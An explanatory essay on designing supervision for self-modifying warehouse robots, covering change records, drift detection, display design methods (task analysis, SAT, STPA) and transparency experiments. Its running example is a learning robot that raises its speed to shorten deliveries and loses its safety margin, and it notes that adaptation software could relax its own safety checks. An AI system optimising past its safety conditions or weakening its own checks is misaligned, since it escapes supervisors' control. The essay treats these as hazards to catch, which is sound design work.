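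Several RoboSAPIENS papers therefore deal with finding better scenarios. The paper on maritime vessels generates waypoints that should force a vessel to adapt, and *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to generate critical situations for a PAL Robotics robot. *UAMTERS* (2026) instead evaluates the test suite through mutation analysis, in which engineers introduce small faults to see whether the tests catch them. If they raised the speed at the junction and every test still passed, they would know that a scenario was missing. This method reveals gaps only for the kinds of fault the engineers thought to introduce.

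### Comparing two versions of a learned policy

Learned policies are especially dependent on behavioural comparison because nobody can read their weights. One cheap method is to give both versions the same recorded sensor readings and compare their commands, without moving the robot. For a speed command, the average difference is

D = (1/N) Σ |π_new(sᵢ) − π_old(sᵢ)|

where sᵢ is one of N recorded situations and π(sᵢ) is the speed that a version chooses there.

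The average can hide the change that matters. If only one in 200 recorded situations comes from the junction and the two versions agree everywhere else, D is 0.5/200, or 0.0025 m/s, which looks negligible. The comparison should therefore also report the largest difference and where it occurs. Another weakness is that the recordings come from the old version's trips, so they may omit situations that only the new version gets into.

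Running both versions in simulation avoids this because each then has to deal with the results of its own actions. The phone-packaging fleet improved greatly with training, but two overall success rates can't show whether the new policy fails in some situations that the old one handled. Comparing the versions scenario by scenario can reveal such failures.

Passing a set of tests without a collision also doesn't rule out future collisions. If a version completes n randomly chosen scenarios without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 such runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. This estimate assumes that the scenarios resemble the robot's real work.

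The ship project that Larsen and colleagues planned has an unusually clear measure of success, the accuracy of the ship's motion predictor. A 2018 refit lengthened the ship, the *Gunnerus*, by 5 m, so the precise model of its old motion no longer fits. When the predictor starts to perform badly, the loop records new data and retrains it. The Legitimate step lets the new version replace the old one only if it predicts better, and otherwise sends the problem back to the Plan step.

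A rule that keeps the better version suits a predictor of a ship's motion, because greater accuracy is the improvement that matters. The same rule would approve Robot 7's new speed, which is better only because it shortens delivery times.

### What the supervisor needs from the comparison

The supervisor needs a list of the safety conditions that held before the modification and no longer hold. For example, the robot used to be able to stop at the junction for a stationary person 0.70 m away, and now it can't. From this list, the supervisor can see what could go wrong and where, without having to read about the hundreds of modifications that broke no condition.

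To work this out, the software needs the sight distance, the robot's braking and a written condition that connects them. Like any runtime monitor, it can't report that a condition no longer holds unless someone has written that condition down.

A before-and-after comparison also misses conditions that failed both before and after the change. Robot 7 couldn't stop in time for somebody walking towards it even at its old speed, so a list of differences wouldn't include this failure. The record should include every relevant condition that currently fails and mark which failures are new.

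The conditions can also change. In Kristensen and colleagues' Refinement pattern, the monitor reports success only while both the original condition and its replacement hold, so an update can make the original condition stricter but can't relax it. Their Weaken pattern allows exceptions. For example, a robot that normally needs more than 30% battery to accept a new goal could accept one at a lower level during a fire.

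They also describe an open pattern, which accepts any condition it receives and relies on the sender to make sure the condition is safe. This seems a poor choice when the sender is the adaptation software, because the robot could then relax the test it has to pass. A relaxed condition should get its own change record, even if the robot's behavior hasn't changed yet.

### A change record for the junction

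The following record assumes that the warehouse has added a stopping-distance check, which ran just after the new speed took effect.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and version | 10:42, settings version 212 replaced version 211 |
| Component | Robot 7's speed setting for the blind junction |
| Old behaviour | Crosses at 0.6 m/s and can stop within 0.30 m |
| New behaviour | Crosses at 1.1 m/s and can stop within 0.825 m |
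| Trigger | The learning component found that faster crossings shortened deliveries |
| Functions affected | Stopping for people at the junction, delivery times |
| Checks done | General cap of 1.5 m/s: passed. Stopping within the visible 0.70 m: failed by 0.125 m |
| Remaining uncertainty | No check with people walking. Sight distance and braking may differ from the stored values |
| How to undo it | Restore version 211 and stop the learning component from changing this setting |

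A list of version numbers might satisfy the legal duty to keep evidence of configuration changes, but a supervisor couldn't act on it. Much of the other information a supervisor needs could come from a MAPLE-K knowledge base. In the design by Baxter and colleagues, Monitor stores the data it observed, Analyse its findings, Plan the intended change, and Legitimate the reasons why the plan passed or failed. These records would supply the trigger for the change, the new behaviour and the checks.

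The design leaves some gaps in the record. Execute has no data of its own to store, but it signals when it has finished. The record needs to include that signal, because approving a plan doesn't itself change the robot. In the TurtleBot application, Legitimate stored nothing either, since the robot switched to its default plan after a rejection. An investigator reading that knowledge base later wouldn't learn why Legitimate had rejected the original plan.

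To record which functions a change affects, a robot needs a model of how its components contribute to its tasks. *Can I do it?* (Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes a knowledge base that contains such a model and is updated with the measured performance of each component. In its example, a robot searches a house for victims, using a camera in good light or a microphone in the dark. If the camera's performance drops, the robot can query the knowledge base to see which configurations still suit the task. A supervisor could use the same links to see which tasks a modified component affects.

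The uncertainty entry should separate doubts about the robot from doubts about its surroundings. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) identifies both as sources of uncertainty. For robot 7, the first kind includes worn brakes, which the maintenance engineer can deal with, and the second includes a misplaced pallet, which the supervisor may be able to have moved straight away.

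The instruction for undoing the change covers both restoring the speed to 0.6 m/s and stopping the learning component. If the component kept running, it would still have the same data and the same incentive to shorten deliveries, so it could raise the speed again within the shift.

### Changes too gradual to notice

The record lists a single time, 10:42, because the speed changed in one step. Continued training usually has no single moment of change to record. Each update moves the weights slightly, and behaviour that was safe on Monday can be unsafe by Friday even though no single update caused the change.

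Suppose robot 7 had instead raised its speed by 0.01 m/s at a time, reaching 1.1 m/s after 50 steps. A rule that reports any single change above 0.05 m/s would report none of these steps, yet from the 41st step onwards, the robot couldn't stop within the distance it sees.

One remedy is to save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the software made at set times, and compare each new version with the last approved checkpoint instead of the version just before it. With the same limit of 0.05 m/s, the software would report the change at the sixth step. This creates a distinct event to record, even though the learning process had none. The interval between checkpoints matters because the robot could become unsafe just after one and stay that way until the next.

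The approved version must not be replaced automatically whenever a new version passes, because the comparison would then again measure only small steps. A person who approves changes can make the same mistake by accepting increases to 0.65 m/s, then 0.70 m/s, then 0.75 m/s, because each seems modest. The record should therefore also show the total change since the manufacturer's assessment.

A threshold based on the safety margin works better than one based on speed. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 m/s uses up 0.085 m of the margin, but going from 0.9 to 1.0 m/s uses up 0.115 m. If the software reported the change when the margin first fell below 0.20 m, the report would come at 0.82 m/s, the 22nd step. The robot could still stop in time through the next 18 steps.

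Measured behaviour is noisier than a stored setting, as the spinning TurtleBot illustrates. A strict threshold produces false alarms, and a loose one misses slow drift. Quality control in factories has long used a method for this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations in the same direction. For robot 7, the running total S after each crossing could be

S_new = max(0, S_old + v − 0.61)

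where v is the measured speed and 0.61 m/s is the expected speed plus a small allowance for noise. One odd crossing at 0.70 m/s adds 0.09, which ordinary crossings at 0.60 m/s then gradually remove. If the speed settles at 0.63 m/s, the total grows by 0.02 each time and reaches an alarm level of 0.20 after ten crossings. A lower alarm level would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

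Small changes to different components can also add up. Robot 7 can stop in time if only its speed changes, from 0.6 to 0.9 m/s. It can also stop in time if its speed stays at 0.6 m/s and another component reduces its braking from 1 to 0.7 m/s² to protect fragile goods. With both changes, it needs about 0.76 m to stop and has only 0.70 m. Each modification would pass if checked separately against the approved version, so the check has to cover the robot as it will be with all its current modifications in place.

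The robot's body can also change while its software stays the same. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda linked to the project, points out that a robot's physical form may vary during operation and that its software has to track these changes. A heavier load or worn brakes could lengthen robot 7's stopping distance even when there is no software modification to record. The software would have to repeat the stopping-distance check after each modification and whenever the load or measured braking changes.

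## Choosing which information is safety-relevant

The change record for the junction has nine fields, and the warehouse produces 800 such records in a shift. At 30 seconds per record, the supervisor would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift reading them, almost all of it on the 796 modifications that are safe.

Information is safety-relevant if it could change what the supervisor should do to prevent harm. This depends on the supervisor's options, so designers can't identify safety-relevant information from the robot's data alone. It makes more sense to start from the decisions the supervisor has to make and work back to the information each one needs. Designers have at least three methods for choosing what to display, and these don't always give the same results.

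### Starting from the supervisor's goals

The most direct method is goal-directed task analysis. In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes how an analyst identifies the operator's goals, then the decisions that serve each goal, and then the information each decision requires. SA, or situation awareness, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Nasser-Dine's *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis* treats the resulting list of requirements as the first step in designing a system that supports SA.

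In the warehouse, the supervisor's goal is for the robots to deliver orders without injuring anyone. To meet it, the supervisor must decide, among other things, whether robot 7 may keep crossing the blind junction. That requires perceiving how fast the robot crosses, understanding that it can no longer stop within the visible stretch of floor, and anticipating when it will cross next. The supervisor doesn't need the version number or the name of the learning component to make this decision.

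Endsley identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how much operators can take in and interpret, so the display should show the margin of −0.125 m so that the supervisor doesn't have to calculate it from the speed.

The method can miss safety-relevant information if the list of decisions is incomplete. If analysts build the list by studying experienced supervisors who have only worked with fixed software, it may leave out the decision about what to do when a robot has changed since the morning. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* describes an alternative for new kinds of process control plants, which have no experts to study. Analysts break the system's goals down into the means of achieving them. For the junction, the goal is stopping for people, and the means are speed, reaction time, braking and sight distance.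 A change to any of these could matter, even if no supervisor has ever had trouble with it.

### Starting from the robot's plans

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from the robot instead. Their model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and usually shortened to SAT, divides what an operator might need to know about a robot or other software agent into three levels. Applied to robot 7, they look like this:

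| Level | Contents | Robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Will cross the junction at 1.1 m/s to deliver an order |
| 2 | Reasoning and the constraints considered | Faster crossings shorten deliveries, and the general cap is 1.5 m/s |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Will cross 2.5 seconds sooner than before |

The levels resemble Endsley's three stages of situation awareness, but they don't build on one another in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust, since a good display should make an operator trust an unreliable robot less.

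The model covers the robot's own projections, but robot 7's learning component doesn't account for sight lines. Its projection in the third row of the table is therefore accurate in what it includes but leaves out the collision. To be useful here, level 3 has to include the result of the separate stopping-distance check.

The model also has no level for what has changed. If robot 7 had been crossing at 1.1 m/s for years, all three rows would look the same except for the comparison with the earlier crossing time. A designer who uses the model for self-modifying robots has to add a comparison with the previous or approved version.

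### Starting from unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed at MIT. Its users first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then ask which commands could cause those hazards, and what the person or program in control would need to know to avoid giving those commands.

The *STPA Handbook* illustrates this with an aircraft's brake controller. The controller is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skids, and engineers therefore supply it with the wheel speeds. The handbook uses the term "process model" for a controller's beliefs about what it controls. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a computer disables a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly has the spacecraft on the ground.

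People have process models too, usually called mental models. At 10:43, a minute after the speed change, the supervisor still believes that robot 7 can stop at the junction. The robot has crossed without trouble all morning, so leaving it alone looks reasonable even though it is unsafe. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to analyse why unsafe actions can seem appropriate at the time, using scenarios from the crash of Air France flight 447. In the warehouse, the display has to correct the supervisor's old belief, and a small speed reading in a corner of the screen probably wouldn't do that.

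The handbook lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for the command to hold robot 7 out of service:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | What the supervisor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Robot 7 keeps running although it can't stop within the visible floor | The stopping margin at the junction |
| Given in the wrong situation | Robot 7 halts in front of an emergency exit | Where the robot would come to rest |
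| Given too early or too late | The hold arrives when the robot is already entering the junction | The time until the next crossing |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The supervisor releases the robot before the engineer has restored the old speed | Which settings are running, and whether the learning component can change them again |

The last row is easy to overlook with the other two methods because they focus on what the robot is doing and tend to neglect whether the supervisor's remedy has worked. According to the handbook, these four categories are provably complete. That completeness applies to the ways a command can go wrong, but analysts still have to identify the hazards. If nobody lists blocked emergency exits as a hazard, the second row will be missing.

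Drawing the flow of commands and information can also show when information is going to the wrong person. The handbook mentions controllers that lack the information they need to choose a safe command, and controllers that receive information they can't act on. The warehouse supervisor could easily have both problems if the screen is full of training statistics but doesn't show the robot's stopping margin.

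### Where the methods disagree

The methods give the same result for the stopping margin, provided the SAT display includes the separate check. They differ most clearly on the robot's reason for changing its speed. SAT gives the reason its own level. The other two methods include it on the display only if some decision depends on it, and the decision to hold robot 7 doesn't, because the supervisor should hold it whatever the reason was.

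Experiments suggest that the value of a reason depends on what the person already knows. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews two experiments in which participants guided a simulated convoy while a program recommended route changes. In the first, participants knew little about the alternative route, and a brief reason, such as dense fog ahead, improved their choices. The improvement disappeared when the program also gave the age of that information, possibly because the age was hard to interpret. In the second, participants had information about both routes, and reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

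These participants had to judge whether a recommendation was sensible, so a reason gave them something to check. A supervisor who learns that robot 7 can't stop in time has much less use for a reason. It could still help later, for example in judging whether to expect the same change in the other 19 robots.

SAT and task analysis also differ on uncertainty. SAT includes it in level 3, but task analysis would include it only if it affected a decision. The evidence reviewed in 2018 is mixed. In a simulation with a supply-carrying robot, displaying uncertainty brought no further benefit. In a study of plans for unmanned vehicles, participants performed best when they were shown uncertainty, though they took longer to respond.

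The form of the display may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues warn that numerical probabilities are confusing and suggest considering ranges instead. For robot 7, "87% confident" would be hard to act on. A stopping distance of 0.78 to 0.87 m, shown next to a visible distance of 0.70 m, is much clearer because even the shortest stopping distance is too long. If the range were 0.65 to 0.75 m, the check would be inconclusive, and the supervisor should treat the change as unverified.

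### What information is worth

These methods produce a list of candidates for the display, but each item takes some of the supervisor's attention. A test from decision theory can help shorten the list. Under this test, an item is worth showing if the expected loss it avoids outweighs the attention it takes.

In the warehouse, the chance p that a modification is unsafe is 4/800, or 0.005. Suppose that an unsafe change that continues causes an average loss L of 2,000, and that restricting a robot costs C = 20 in delayed orders, both in the same units. A supervisor who knows nothing else about a modification has two options:

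- Letting the robot continue costs pL = 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 on average.
- Restricting the robot costs 20.

The supervisor should therefore let it continue. With perfect information, the supervisor would restrict the robot only when the change was unsafe, at an average cost of pC = 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. The value V of perfect information is the difference between the two:

V = min(pL, C) − pC = 10 − 0.1 = 9.9

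This is the most that information about whether a modification is safe could be worth to the supervisor. A real check is worth less because it misses some unsafe changes and raises some false alarms.

Perfect information about all 800 modifications in a shift would be worth 800 × 9.9 = 7,920. Software that could identify the four unsafe changes could provide that full value with only four messages, each worth 2,000 − 20 = 1,980. The supervisor could infer that the other 796 changes were safe because the software sent no messages about them. Raw change records would take far more attention and be worth less, because the supervisor would have to work out which four changes were unsafe.

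By this test, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights, has no value to the supervisor, even if it helps predict risk. Restricting the robot is worthwhile only when the chance that a change is unsafe exceeds C/L, which is 1%. Suppose a high learning rate raises that chance from 0.5% to 0.8% and a low one reduces it to 0.3%. The supervisor should let the robot continue in both cases. The TNO experts' low score for naming the type of learning fits this result. The developer, who can change the learning rate, may well find it useful.

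The calculation assumes that restricting the robot prevents the whole loss and that the supervisor understands the message and acts in time. It also assumes that injuries, delays and attention can be expressed in one unit. Attention is particularly hard to convert. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that acquiring and maintaining situation awareness uses considerable mental resources and is part of the crew's workload. The tenth item on a screen probably adds more to the supervisor's workload than the first, because it competes with the other nine for attention.

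Testing items one at a time can also give the wrong answer. Knowing only that Robot 7 needs 0.825 m to stop, or only that it can see 0.70 m, wouldn't change the supervisor's decision, so each item would fail the test. Together they show that the robot is dangerous, because it can't stop within the distance it can see. The designer should test the combination or display the margin between the two distances.

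### Harms that are too rare to estimate

The test is least reliable for the most serious harms, because an error in estimating a tiny probability can reverse the result. Suppose the designer estimates that a type of change has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing somebody, and the warehouse counts a death as a loss of 1,000,000. Information about the change is then worth at most about 1. If reading it takes attention worth 2, the designer should leave it out. But if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the information is worth about 10 and belongs on the display.

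The warehouse's staff could hardly tell these two cases apart. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test scenarios, they would need 300,000 changes of this kind without a death to rule out the higher chance with 95% confidence. That would take 375 shifts even if all 800 daily modifications were of this kind, and by then the learning components might be producing quite different changes.

Asking people to estimate the chance instead may not help much. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people misjudge probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that the choice of scale makes this worse. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small as a probability but fivefold as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1.

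STPA avoids the problem because its users don't estimate how likely the harm is. A command counts as unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in the worst case, even if that case is improbable or a safeguard already exists. This is where STPA conflicts most with the expected-loss test. A designer relying on expected loss might omit a rare fatal hazard. Relying only on STPA could lead the designer to display nearly everything, because so many changes could hurt somebody under bad enough conditions.

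A sensible compromise is to give STPA priority for serious injuries. The robot should show the supervisor any information needed to avoid a command that could kill or maim, however small that information's calculated value. The manufacturer can then use the expected-loss test to choose what else the robot should show. Where an automatic limit could prevent the injury, the manufacturer should still build that first.

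### What a selective display can hide

A display that omits information can hide a danger nobody foresaw. Suppose robot 7 learns to drive closer to the shelving, where pickers sometimes stand on ladders. If none of the safety conditions covers ladders, no check will fail, and the software will classify the change as harmless. A supervisor who could see all the information might notice the danger.

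*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) makes a similar objection to robots that alert people only when they detect something abnormal in their own behaviour, because a robot may not recognise its own misbehaviour. The paper argues that users should be able to request information about a robot's goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability at any time, along with reports of unexpected events.

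But they reject showing everyone everything all the time, because the overload could make the system unusable, especially with many robots. They recommend layered access, in which each user can choose between an overview and more detail, with preset views for different groups. In the warehouse, the supervisor might see a map of all 20 robots, select robot 7 to see its margins, and open the change record from there.

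For safety, the overview should show the worst margin in the fleet and which robot it belongs to. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that the top layer could present a group of robots as a single entity with average values, but an average can hide a change in one robot. Robot 7's extra 0.5 m/s would raise the average speed setting of 20 robots by only 0.025 m/s.

Layered access works well against overload but only partly protects against unforeseen hazards, because people rarely look for details unless something has made them suspicious. In the ladder example, the supervisor would have no reason to open the record. It helps to show the robots' planned paths on the map even when no check has failed. A supervisor who knows about the ladders could then spot a path that runs too close to the shelves.

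The maintenance engineer could also read a random sample of the change records. A sample of eight records out of 800 has about a 4% chance per shift of including at least one of the four unsafe changes, which is far too low to protect people during that shift. Over 100 similar shifts, the chance rises to about 98%. If the engineer recognises the danger, the missing condition can be added to the automatic checks.

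### Sorting the contents of the display

The warehouse needs only four places to put information: an alert, the permanent display, a layer that opens on request, and the log. The supervisor never reads the log, but later audits depend on it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that the field has not yet agreed on how to audit the changes a robot makes to itself.

Rules written for conventional robots may not cover changes like robot 7's. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes an example requirement to notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations, because operators who misunderstand the system's state may act wrongly or fail to act. Robot 7 became dangerous without changing mode, so the display also needs alerts for lost safety margins.

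The supervisor should have some freedom to rearrange the display, but not to switch off warnings of serious danger. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an assistant for pilots with a similar limit. It always alerts the pilot when a sensor error reaches the safety threshold and stays silent when the error is in the normal range. For errors in between, it learns when the pilot wants an alert. A warehouse display that learned this way would need its own change records, because it might stop showing a warning that it used to show.

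The following division suits the invented warehouse. Other sites would need their own analysis, particularly if the supervisor could do more than stop a robot, start it or move it to safety.

| Information | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lost safety margin | Interrupt now | The supervisor may have to hold the robot before its next crossing |
| Unverified change to speed, braking or the detection of people | Interrupt now | Holding the robot pays if the chance that the change is unsafe exceeds 1% |
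| Sensor fault that affects the detection of people | Interrupt now | The robot may not brake for someone in its path |
| Failed hold or rollback | Interrupt now | The supervisor would otherwise believe that the danger was over |
| Rollback option | Interrupt now, as part of the alert | The supervisor needs to know whether the engineer can restore a safe version |
| Planned motion | Always visible | It can reveal dangers that no check covers |
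| Operating mode and current restrictions | Always visible | They affect which commands are safe |
| Smallest safety margin of each robot | Always visible | It shows which robot needs attention first |
| Time of the last update from each robot and monitor | Always visible | Silence could mean a lost connection |
| Sensor fault with a working backup | Always visible | The robot can continue, but the backup could also fail |
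| Reason for the change | On request | It rarely affects whether to hold the robot, but it may show whether others will change too |
| Confidence in a passed check | On request | It matters to the supervisor mainly when the range crosses the safe limit, and the change then counts as unverified |
| Changes that passed every check | On request | They may explain behaviour that the supervisor finds odd |
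| Exact difference in code or weights | Log only | The engineer and developer need it for repairs |
| Learning rate | Log only | It changes none of the supervisor's decisions |
| Training data | Log only | The developer needs it to find the cause, but the supervisor can't assess it during a shift |

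## How much information a supervisor can use

Sorting information into alerts, a permanent display, details on request and a log reduces what the supervisor has to read, but the supervisor may still misunderstand or ignore what remains. Researchers have tested this mostly in experiments on transparency, meaning how much of its own workings a robot or program shows to people. These experiments give fairly good evidence that transparency helps people understand a machine and accept its good decisions. The warehouse supervisor's job is to catch bad decisions, and the evidence that transparency helps with that is weaker.

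### Watching a robot with and without its decisions

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports two experiments with a small tracked robot that moved around a pen looking for people. The robot switched between six drives, such as roaming, backing away from an obstacle, and checking whether a source of heat was a person. A live diagram showed the drives and highlighted the active ones.

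In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, 23 of them with the display. They then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which video each person had seen scored the answers from 0 to 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, and the researchers turned the display on for some periods and off for others. The display helped by a similar amount, about 0.9 standard deviations (p = 0.0013).

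People judged their own understanding poorly. In the video experiment, 68% of those without the display said they understood the robot's objective, almost as many as the 74% with it. A manufacturer therefore can't find out whether a display works by asking supervisors if it is clear.

Even with help, people understood only part of what they saw. Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that accuracy never rose above 59% in any of his experiments, including those with larger online samples. These observers also had only one robot to watch and no decisions to make. A display of this kind would highlight the same drive whether robot 7 was moving at 0.6 m/s or 1.1 m/s, because at either speed it would be delivering an order through the same junction.

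### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles resemble the supervisor's job more closely. In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed several vehicles while a program recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first plan was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level because of outside information, such as new intelligence.

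*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, gives the results. The first row below is the second row minus the gains reported in the review.

| What the program showed | Correct plans accepted | Incorrect plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and its reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, its reasoning and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% |

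Neither workload nor response time increased, which is the most encouraging result for a display of uncertainty. But participants with the fullest display still accepted about one in five incorrect plans.

Later experiments had less encouraging results for bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 missions each. For each mission, a program called the Recommender advised which of two vehicles to send, and its advice was right 75% of the time. Participants always saw how the Recommender weighed time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In half the missions, they also saw bar charts of its calculations, including the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain.

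The table shows the effect of the fuller display. Partial eta squared measures effect size, and by convention 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Outcome | With the fuller display | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | More often | 0.34 |
| Rejecting incorrect advice | No significant difference | – |
| Bias towards agreeing | Stronger | 0.18 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | Shorter | 0.09 |
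| Perceived workload | Lower | 0.07 |
| Trust | Higher | 0.05 |

The second row is discouraging for robot 7, whose reasoning leaves out sight distance. When the Recommender overlooked a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the bar chart, so an attentive participant could have spotted the error. If students who had just trained on the display didn't get better at noticing such omissions, a supervisor with 20 robots probably won't either.

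A rise in overall accuracy can hide this problem. If q is the share of advice that is wrong, H the share of correct advice that people accept, and R the share of incorrect advice that they reject, overall accuracy A is

A = (1 − q)H + qR

In this experiment q was 0.25, so raising H by ten percentage points would raise A by 7.5 points even if R didn't change. In the warehouse, where 4 of 800 modifications are unsafe, q is 0.005. A supervisor who approved every modification without looking would be 99.5% accurate and would miss all four unsafe ones. Tests of a supervisor's display should therefore report R separately.

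Other studies also found that transparency made people more ready to agree. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a similar task with tight deadlines and found the same bias towards agreeing. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, people given more transparency rejected less of the bad advice. One likely reason is that people check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led participants to verify the automation less and decide faster. The researchers counted this as a benefit, and saving time on checks is useful when the advice is right. When the stakes of a mission were higher, participants checked more and rejected more of the incorrect advice, but their workload was also higher.

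Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether it helps to label each piece of advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they explained as 90% and 60%. The labels had no overall benefit. Participants agreed more when confidence was high and less when it was low. When it was low, they caught more errors but also rejected more good advice.

This result is compatible with Mercado's because the two displays showed different kinds of information. A statement such as "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed" identifies something to check, whereas "somewhat confident" only gives a reason for doubt. For robot 7, a note that nobody has measured the sight distance since the shelves moved would be more useful than a confidence label.

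### What reviews and professional operators add

Bhaskara's review covers five studies from 2015 and 2016, including Mercado's. Showing the program's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information didn't reliably improve it further. In one study, participants planning routes for a team of soldiers and a robot used more fuel when the display added predictions to the reasoning. In another, predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the advantage disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes a similar pattern for trust, which rose with transparency but rose no further when the interface added uncertainty.

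*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation by Koen van de Merwe, includes a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments. The review found that transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload, both when people responded to a program's proposals and when they supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. The average result is a reason to try transparency, but the experiments differed too much for it to predict the effect of a particular screen.

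Some of the research tested professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation, transparency in that setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Tatasciore and colleagues cite other studies of nuclear plant control, soldiers' manoeuvres and automated driving that generally support transparency. They add that experts in such studies often monitor a system and intervene if necessary, whereas students respond to one recommendation at a time.

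The evidence for the bias towards agreeing therefore comes mainly from students and other novices doing computer tasks, and the evidence for gains in understanding a robot comes mainly from members of the public. The professionals were also tested in experiments rather than on ordinary shifts. A supervisor eight hours into a shift may be more skilled than a student but also more tired.

A more serious gap is that the machines in the main experiments weren't learning. The tracked robot followed a fixed plan, and the researchers decided in advance how often the Recommender would be wrong. Participants also learned after every mission whether the advice had been correct, which gave them 200 chances to work out how much to trust it. By contrast, Robot 7 was safe for a stationary person at the junction until 10:42 and dangerous afterwards, and the supervisor may get no feedback until somebody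 is hurt. The experiments can't show how quickly a supervisor would notice such a change, or whether trust earned before 10:42 would slow them down.

### How a supervisor's attention fails

People often use "overload" for several different problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

The simplest limit is divided attention. A supervisor who watches 20 robots equally sees each one 5% of the time, so they are unlikely to be looking at robot 7 during any particular three-second crossing.

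Clutter causes a different delay, because the supervisor has to find the important item among others that look like it. At half a second per line, finding one entry in an unsorted list of 800 would take 200 seconds on average. Sorting by safety margin removes most of this delay, since robot 7 would then be at the top. Some lines would be no use even once found. Theodorou and colleagues cite research in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered technical inputs such as sensor readings.

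Removing information doesn't help with loss of vigilance, which sets in when too little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for objects such as tools missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Unsafe changes in the warehouse are even rarer, at 0.5% of modifications, or one every two hours.

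Frequent false alarms teach people to respond less. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms turned out to be true. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a supervisor who responds to one alert in ten may ignore a true one without knowing it. Similarly, in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, many pilots disagreed with a system's advice about ice on the aircraft whenever its confidence was low, even when the advice was right.

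Finally, a fluent explanation can make people feel they have understood. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its decisions aloud, which improved listeners' understanding of it about as much as a visual display did. But in Wortham's thesis, speech also greatly increased people's confidence that they understood the robot, and he suggests that talking robots may deceive us more easily than silent ones. If robot 7 announced in a pleasant voice that it was crossing faster to deliver an order on time, the supervisor might well stop looking for a problem.

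### Alarm limits from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have struggled with excessive alarms for decades, and their guidance includes figures for how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about twelve an hour as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

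These limits come largely from experience in real control rooms, including a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in the 1990s. The work was made more urgent by accidents such as the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, before which two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. The limits are sensible rules of thumb, but no experiment has shown that danger begins at the seventh alarm in an hour.

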